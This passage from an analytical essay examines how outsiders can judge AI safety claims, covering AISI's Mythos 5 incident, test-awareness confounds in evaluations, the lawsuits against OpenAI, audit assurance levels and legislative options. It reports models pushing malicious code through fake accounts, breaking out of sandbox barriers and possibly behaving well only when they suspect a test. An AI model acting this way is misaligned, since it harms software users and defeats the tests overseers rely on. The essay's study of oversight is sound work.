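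In August, AISI said that its investigations "have not evidenced" any real-world harm. UK AISI's later *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that "no real-world harm was caused". The extra weeks of work may justify the stronger claim, but failing to find harm does not establish that there was none. The change in wording is easy to miss, but a patient reader could notice it without any technical knowledge.

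### The low-risk rating of Mythos 5.2

Later Anthropic models did much better in AISI's simulated scenarios. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. But they were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is real and how much comes from the models recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

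The same difficulty affects Anthropic's rating of Mythos 5.2, released in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. In a test environment with deliberately weak barriers, the model used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI tested a version before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation.

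To see how much suspicion can matter, let r be the share of runs in which a model misbehaves and s the share in which it suspects a test. The rate of misbehaviour in runs without suspicion is at most r ÷ (1 − s), which is the rate if all the misbehaviour occurs in those runs. It is at least (r − s) ÷ (1 − s), which is the rate if as much of the misbehaviour as possible occurs in runs with suspicion. If a formula gives a value below 0% or above 100%, the bound is 0% or 100% instead.

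| Model and assumption | Misbehaved | Suspected a test | Possible rate when not suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, counting suspicions it wrote down | 60% | 2% | 59% to 61% |
| Mythos 5, if it silently suspected more often | 60% | 45% | 27% to 100% |
| Mythos 5.2, combining figures from two tests | 3.1% | 96% | 0% to 78% |

(The 45% is how often Mythos 5 identified the test as one of alignment when researchers asked it afterwards. The last row is only an illustration, because the 3.1% comes from Anthropic's test and the 96% from AISI's.)

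The bad result for Mythos 5 is fairly easy to interpret, because a rate of at least 27% would still be alarming. The good result for Mythos 5.2 is, by itself, weak evidence of how the model acts when it thinks nobody is testing it. A hygiene inspector whom every restaurant recognises has a similar problem judging how kitchens are run on other days. The true rate is probably far below 78%, if only because Anthropic's staff would presumably have noticed, but outsiders can't see the records that would confirm this.

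A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less if it is just as suspicious during real work, since its behaviour in tests should then carry over. AISI notes that some models say they are in a simulation even when they aren't. Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, but in 89% of them it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated. It might be more careful if it thought real people were involved, although the attacks broke its instructions either way.

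By early December, laypeople had no verdict on Mythos 5.2 that they could rely on as they could on CIRG's. They could reasonably believe that the model behaves much better than Mythos 5 in tests, and treat "low" as the company's estimate. Lack of access was only part of the problem, since AISI had access to the model. There is also no agreed way to correct a test result for the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

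### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

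If these cases go to trial, laypeople will decide them. Judges rarely have technical training, and some of the cases may go to juries, depending on each state's law and what the state is asking for. But a court, unlike a reader of a system card, can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its employees answer questions under oath. Both sides' experts can then argue from much the same evidence, whereas a company's critics usually have less evidence than the company does. More evidence won't guarantee a good decision, as the mock juries described earlier showed.

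Judges and jurors may be better suited to assessing what OpenAI told the public than how often ChatGPT's safeguards failed. Anyone can read the public statements. Under US consumer-protection law, the test is generally whether a statement would mislead a reasonable consumer, and ordinary people are well placed to say what a parent would understand by "safe". Internal emails may show what the company knew. How often the safeguards failed is a more technical question, and shocking conversations can't answer it because lawyers choose the worst ones. A few dozen such conversations could come from a safeguard that hardly works, or from one that nearly always works if enough people use it.

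A layperson could conclude in October that the allegations were serious and that several states thought them worth the cost of a lawsuit. The nine states should not be counted as nine independent findings, since they may rely on many of the same incidents and on each other's work. Most attorneys general are also elected, and protecting children is popular with voters. It makes sense to leave open whether OpenAI misled anyone until a court has heard evidence from both sides.

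A verdict could take years, and it would concern versions of ChatGPT that few people still use. There may never be one, because companies often settle without admitting fault. Courts also often let companies keep internal documents confidential. Even a clear win for the states would establish only that OpenAI had made misleading statements about its product, not how dangerous the current version is.

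### What the quick verdicts had in common

| Case | Evidence open to outsiders | Who has judged it | Agreed measure | Time to a usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published lattice results | Full proofs | CIRG, NIST and any interested expert | Operations needed to break the standards | Same day in public, after two weeks in private |
| Secret cryptography findings | Almost none | Officials and the companies | Probably the same | None by 5 December |
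| Mythos 5 incident | Detailed reports, but not the full transcripts | AISI and Anthropic, with METR to follow | For what happened, but not for why | One week for what happened, twelve for part of why |
| Mythos 5.2 rating | Summaries of tests | Anthropic, with some tests by AISI | None that allows for suspicion | None by 5 December |
| ChatGPT lawsuits | Complaints and public statements | Nobody yet | A legal standard | Probably years |

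The lattice case was easy to settle because it had a proof that could be checked, but most safety claims, such as the claim that a chatbot is safe for children, can't be proved mathematically. The Mythos 5 incident is more encouraging because a week was enough to establish the main facts without a proof. The events had left traces on a public website, and both organisations accepted that they had happened.

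Access appears to be necessary in most cases but not sufficient. Cryptographers had a good measure for the disputed findings but could not apply it because the findings were secret. AISI could run Mythos 5.2 but had no measure that showed whether it behaved well only when observed. Early access is also much of the reason CIRG reached its verdict quickly. If Anthropic had given the panel nothing before 30 November, rumours might have continued for another two weeks.

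Independence is harder to assess, because none of the judges was fully independent. NIST was defending its own standards, and AISI was investigating its own accident. Their accounts were still useful, partly because other people could check some of the facts and partly because AISI admitted things that reflected badly on it. Independence probably matters most when the evidence stays private, because there is then no other protection against a biased summary.

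An agreed measure can show how much an attack weakens a system without settling what to do about it. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated work needed to break the smallest version fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, while the larger versions remained impractical to break. Those numbers are precise, but when the article appeared, it was unclear whether NIST or HAWK's designers would change anything in response.

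These four cases are a weak basis for generalising. Three of them involve Anthropic, which publishes more about its failures than some of its competitors, so other companies' claims may be harder to check. All four attracted press coverage, whereas most claims in a system card attract none. The lattice results had every advantage at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each one contributed. The secret findings come closest to a controlled comparison because the field and the week were the same, but they may have differed in seriousness as well as secrecy.

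The cases also can't show what laypeople believed, because nobody seems to have surveyed the public at each stage. Many people probably concluded in early December that AI had broken all encryption. Researchers could learn more by randomly choosing a few dozen claims from new system cards, before anyone knows which will become controversial. They would record who can see the evidence and how to measure the answer, then check after a year which claims outsiders had settled. A small panel of laypeople could judge the same claims every few months, which would show whether public confidence changes with the evidence or only with the headlines.

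## Democratic oversight when outsiders cannot check a claim

Voters do not approve AI models, but they elect the people who decide what companies may release, and they share the risk if a company is wrong. Most of the evidence about that risk belongs to the company that sells the model. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Dario Amodei acknowledged in a September 2026 essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete.

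Citizens who accept an AI company's safety claim when outsiders cannot check it are like a patient who agrees to an operation when the only figures on its risks come from cases the surgeon picked. The patient's consent does little to justify the risk if nobody could have told them had the figures been wrong, even if the surgeon is honest and the patient is right to go ahead. Anderson thinks policy can be legitimate if citizens can tell whether trustworthy experts agree, but this doesn't help when most of the experts can't see the evidence either.

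Professionals could check the evidence on the public's behalf, or citizens chosen by lot could decide what to do about the risk. Governments could also change the rules so that less depends on whether anyone believes the company.

### What an audit would examine

About nine in ten Americans say they support independent review of the most powerful AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how such a review could work. Outside auditors would use information the public never sees to check a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards.

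They argue that publishing more would not be enough. Some details would help attackers or competitors, so companies can legitimately keep them secret. Others mean little to non-experts. Outsiders also have good reason to doubt a company's assessment of itself. For example, publishing Amazon's report on Fable 5 in full might have taught people the jailbreak. An auditor could have read it and published a conclusion, as accountants do after reading a company's private books.

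In the deeper audits, auditors would test versions of a model without safeguards and read samples of its training and testing logs. They would check how the company uses its computing power, which could reveal a model it hadn't mentioned. They would also read incident reports and records of decisions, and interview staff about how the company really decides a model is ready.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because a true finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. Auditors might examine the safest model while staff use a riskier one internally. The company might loosen a filter a week after the auditors leave. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still help with them as one step in a long automated task. The public product might be secure while the computers that store the model are not, so a thief could copy the model and run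 it without safeguards.

Audits would vary in depth, so the plan has four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much an audit can rule out.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take more skill to bring out; anything the company hides on purpose |
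| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless practice; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large training runs the company did not disclose | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

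(The costs are loose estimates.)

At level 1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they would rerun some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. Level 4 would include surprise inspections and several independent teams, an approach borrowed from arms treaty verification.

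Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only if serious investment began soon. So for now, a clean audit can mostly rule out carelessness but not a determined attempt to deceive.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already evaluate models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain if audits became routine. This is a reason to be careful with the contributors' estimates of cost and timing. Their case against relying on publication alone is easier to accept, since anyone can see why a company shouldn't publish instructions for breaking its safeguards.

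### The access pledges and what followed

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier and promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic. This access would be "employee-like", so evaluators would see roughly what staff can see. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI within hours.

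Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that included independent audits. The accord has moral rather than legal force (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitments are still voluntary and set no date for completing the audits, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December.

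Anthropic acted first on access for outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators.

OpenAI followed a month later with a narrower arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four partners. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

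NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners and thought the programme might well satisfy the White House accord, but not the promise of employee-level access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by early December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

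The public knows about these limits partly because Apollo negotiated the right to disclose them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. This right may be as useful to laypeople as any of the technical findings, because without it they couldn't tell how much to trust a clean result from Apollo.

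### Who pays and chooses the auditor

Companies usually choose their own evaluators and often pay them. Even honest, skilled auditors can then give the public a false picture. The independent evaluator in the earlier example passed 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, so one pass raised a layperson's belief from 50% to 82%. But suppose the company may try up to three such auditors, one after another, and publishes only a pass:

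- chance that a safe model gets a pass: 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%
- chance that an unsafe model gets a pass: 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

If the auditors make their mistakes independently, the published pass now justifies only 67% confidence. Nobody has lied, and the published report looks the same as if the company had hired one auditor. A public register listing every audit before it begins would solve this problem by making any missing report visible.

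A register would not stop an auditor from softening a conclusion to keep a client. Brundage and colleagues worry about this even when the work is unpaid, because evaluators still depend on companies for access to the next model. They discuss having insurers, regulators or business customers pay for audits instead, or funding them through an industry-wide levy. An insurer that has to cover the damage has a reason to want an accurate audit. But Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on which arrangement works best, and they don't recommend one.

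Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. But Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025. The partnership may be too small a part of Accenture's business to affect its judgment, but laypeople can discover this kind of interest for themselves and ask about it.

Laypeople would still have to judge the auditors, which is Levy's objection again. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Someone would then have to trust this new body, but that is an easier task, because a few lasting institutions with public records are simpler to assess than the hundreds of new claims that come with every model.

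Auditors may also lack good enough methods. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The UK's testers had access to Mythos 5.2 and still could not say how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

An audit also needs a standard to judge a company against. Existing laws contain few detailed safety standards, so auditors would often have to use the company's own policy, and a company with a lax policy could pass easily. In one of the plan's sample conclusions, the auditor agrees that the risk from a company's models is "currently low", which again mixes an estimate with a value judgment.

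### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, starts from the September pledges. Several company leaders now say development should slow down, but none can safely slow down alone. The US and Chinese governments have the same problem with each other, and American companies use fear of China as their main argument against binding rules.

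Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each could leave and catch a hare. All of them would prefer a share of the stag, so they leave only if they stop trusting the others to stay.

Trust matters here because companies can choose to slow down without being forced if each has good enough evidence that the other will too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies each get 5 points if both slow down. A company that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and a company that slows down alone gets 0. A company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* can expect 5 × *p* points from slowing down, so it should do so when *p* is above 60%.

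Landemore and Tang conclude that a slowdown requires verification and a witness whom every party finds credible. Evaluators inside the companies can help with verification, but the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds, so the evaluators "cannot reassure a rival, let alone a rival government". Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

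There is a lot to be said for letting people chosen by lot from around the world help decide how fast AI development should go. The right pace depends on how much risk to accept in return for earlier benefits, such as new medicines, which is largely a question of values. Most of those chosen would have no shares in AI companies and no election to win. People who will never vote in an American or Chinese election would also have some say over a risk that affects them.

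The argument depends, however, on the companies being in a stag hunt. If a company that races while its rival slows down gets 6 points instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does, because 6 is more than 5 and 3 is more than 0. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance alone can't solve. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown, because continued racing might ruin everyone. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting military dominance would disagree, and hearing from an assembly that its rival had slowed down would make racing more attractive to it.

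An assembly also wouldn't be much better than anyone else at detecting cheating. A government that suspects a hidden training run will want inspectors and records of computing power. An assembly would add little to the factual findings of inspectors with good access, and it couldn't make up for poor access. It could still give legitimacy to the limit that the inspectors enforce, although Lafont would object if its decision bound billions of people who had not heard the same evidence.

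### Which questions an assembly should decide

In a short forum essay, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) divides the work into four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that could be dangerous if it spread. They are also too slow to choose the response in an emergency, but they can set limits for officials in advance and later review whether those limits were kept.

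This fits what earlier panels on AI did, since nearly all their recommendations concerned values or procedures. It would also have helped in June 2026. An assembly meeting that spring could have proposed, for instance, that officials may suspend a model for up to ten days if they give their evidence to an independent tester, and that they must publish their reasons for any extension. Officials could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but the public would have known what they were allowed to do and when they had to explain it.

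Reviewing a decision afterwards is probably harder than Xiyue suggests. An assembly could see from public sources how quickly officials acted in June, but whether that speed was reasonable depends partly on what Amazon's report said. Reviewers who can't read the report would have to rely on the officials they are reviewing. The assembly would therefore need a legal right to see documents, or at least an independent investigator who can read them on its behalf.

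### Duties to disclose

Most existing laws on frontier AI require companies to publish information. California's SB 1047 would have made developers liable for some severe harms, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The code also requires independent evaluation if the company can find qualified evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, many developers had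 signed the code by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

A published framework turns vague assurances into specific promises that a regulator can punish a company for breaking, though the framework doesn't show that a model is safe. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company's safety claim can therefore have legal consequences even if no customer relied on it.

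But companies can satisfy these laws without telling the public much. The laws require companies to have a framework, but not a good one, and the frameworks that SaferAI scored did badly. The reporting rules also have gaps. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with a federal draft. The state definitions of a critical safety incident mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. The jailbreak of Fable 5 apparently injured nobody, so it probably would not have counted.

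### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees often know which test the company left out of its report, and letting them say so places little burden on the public. Under SB 53, developers may not punish staff who work on managing critical risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. A federal draft from June 2026 also included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, although it could have overridden the state laws.

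Protecting staff who speak up also changes what people can infer when nobody does. Suppose a company's staff occasionally raise false alarms, and a layperson is 50% confident that the company is hiding no serious danger.

| | Chance that someone speaks up if there is a hidden danger | Chance that someone speaks up if there is none | Belief that there is none, if nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak protection | 10% | 2% | 52% |
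| Strong protection | 60% | 5% | 70% |

Employees' silence is some evidence of safety when the law strongly protects whistleblowers, even if no employee ever uses that law, but it is almost no evidence when protection is weak.

Whistleblowers can be mistaken, or angry with their employer for unrelated reasons, and many hold company shares that give them a motive to keep quiet. Their allegations are often contested too. A whistleblower helps most by telling an auditor or a court which documents to ask for, because then the public doesn't have to choose between the employee's word and the company's.

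### Liability

If the law makes a developer pay for the harm its models cause, the public doesn't have to predict whether a safeguard will hold. The developer knows more about the risk than anyone else, and liability gives it a financial reason to act on what it knows. If it wants insurance, it also has to convince an insurer, who will lose money by being too trusting.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that relies on liability for severe harm, as a last resort, to give its other duties consequences. It warns that the framework states this liability only as a principle, without doing the hard work of turning it into a usable standard.

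Liability is weakest for the largest risks. If a disaster would cost $2 trillion and the company is worth $500 billion, its owners can lose at most a quarter of that amount, so they have too little reason to prevent it. Insurers face the same limit, and some have begun to exclude harm from AI. A lawsuit also requires an injured person who can show what caused the injury. Mythos 5's failed attack on a public software project left little to sue over, but it was a warning that regulators should have been able to act on.

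### The burden of proof and the three federal bills

Someone has to decide what happens when the evidence doesn't settle whether a model is safe. Suppose a fair observer is 50% confident that a new model is safe. On the same evidence, the company could release the model if the government had to show it was probably dangerous to block it, but not if the company first had to show it was at least 95% likely to be safe.

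The burden of proof also affects how much evidence there is. If the government has to prove danger, a company benefits from withholding bad results and avoiding tests that might produce them. Requiring the company to prove safety gives it a reason to run tests and share the results. It will still prefer to share the good ones, so this requirement works best alongside audits.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress in December 2026 that would shift the burden by different amounts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

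| Bill | Who would test models | What a developer would need before release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards to meet |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government's approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | To meet safety standards set by the government |

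The MONITOR Act puts the burden on developers most directly, but Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest overall. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve, which would give Landemore and Tang's limit on pace some legal force within the US. But most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months, and Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months.

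The main objection to putting the burden of proof on developers is that even a developer with a safe model may be unable to meet it, because nobody can prove that a safeguard has no weakness. A strict standard could keep useful models from people who need them, such as the security teams who lost Fable 5 in June. Small companies might also be unable to afford the tests. The law should therefore specify what kind of evidence is enough. Otherwise, the developer only has to satisfy whichever official is in charge. Lawmakers also have to decide openly how much delay they will accept to avoid a given amount of risk.

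Regulators also need staff and independence. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that an approval requirement is only as strong as the enforcing agency's capacity. It suggests that with only about five frontier companies, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new private industry could. Before the June dispute, however, officials had reportedly told the government's own testers to stop publishing. Any of these bills would serve voters better if it required the regulator to publish its reasons, with only the dangerous details removed.

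Companies also try to influence the rules. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, published in October, Hashim (2026) criticised a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. He judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Laypeople can learn from cases like this without understanding the models, by comparing what a company says about the danger with the rules it asks for.

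### Who should judge which claim

None of these arrangements suits every claim. Auditors can examine private evidence, but they shouldn't decide how much risk the public accepts. Citizens can make that decision, though they need others to run the tests. Courts can force a company to hand over documents, but they take years. Claims about behaviour are the hardest to assign because even auditors with full access may be unable to settle them. What happens to the model then depends on who bears the burden of proof.

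| Type of claim | Who should judge it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Auditors, or government testers for the most dangerous abilities | They can run the model without safeguards, on tasks the company did not choose. |
| How well its safeguards hold | Auditors, with regulators deciding whether to suspend the model | Finding a weakness takes skill and secret details, and a serious one may require a decision within hours. |
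| How the model tends to behave | Auditors with long-term access | The model may recognise a test, so they also need records of real use. |
| How much risk there is overall | Regulators for the estimate, citizens for the acceptable level | The estimate needs evidence from several companies and from governments, but how much risk to accept is a question of values. |
| What the company has done or promised | Courts, with citizens and journalists checking the public record | A court can order documents and testimony, and anyone can compare a promise with what the company later did. |
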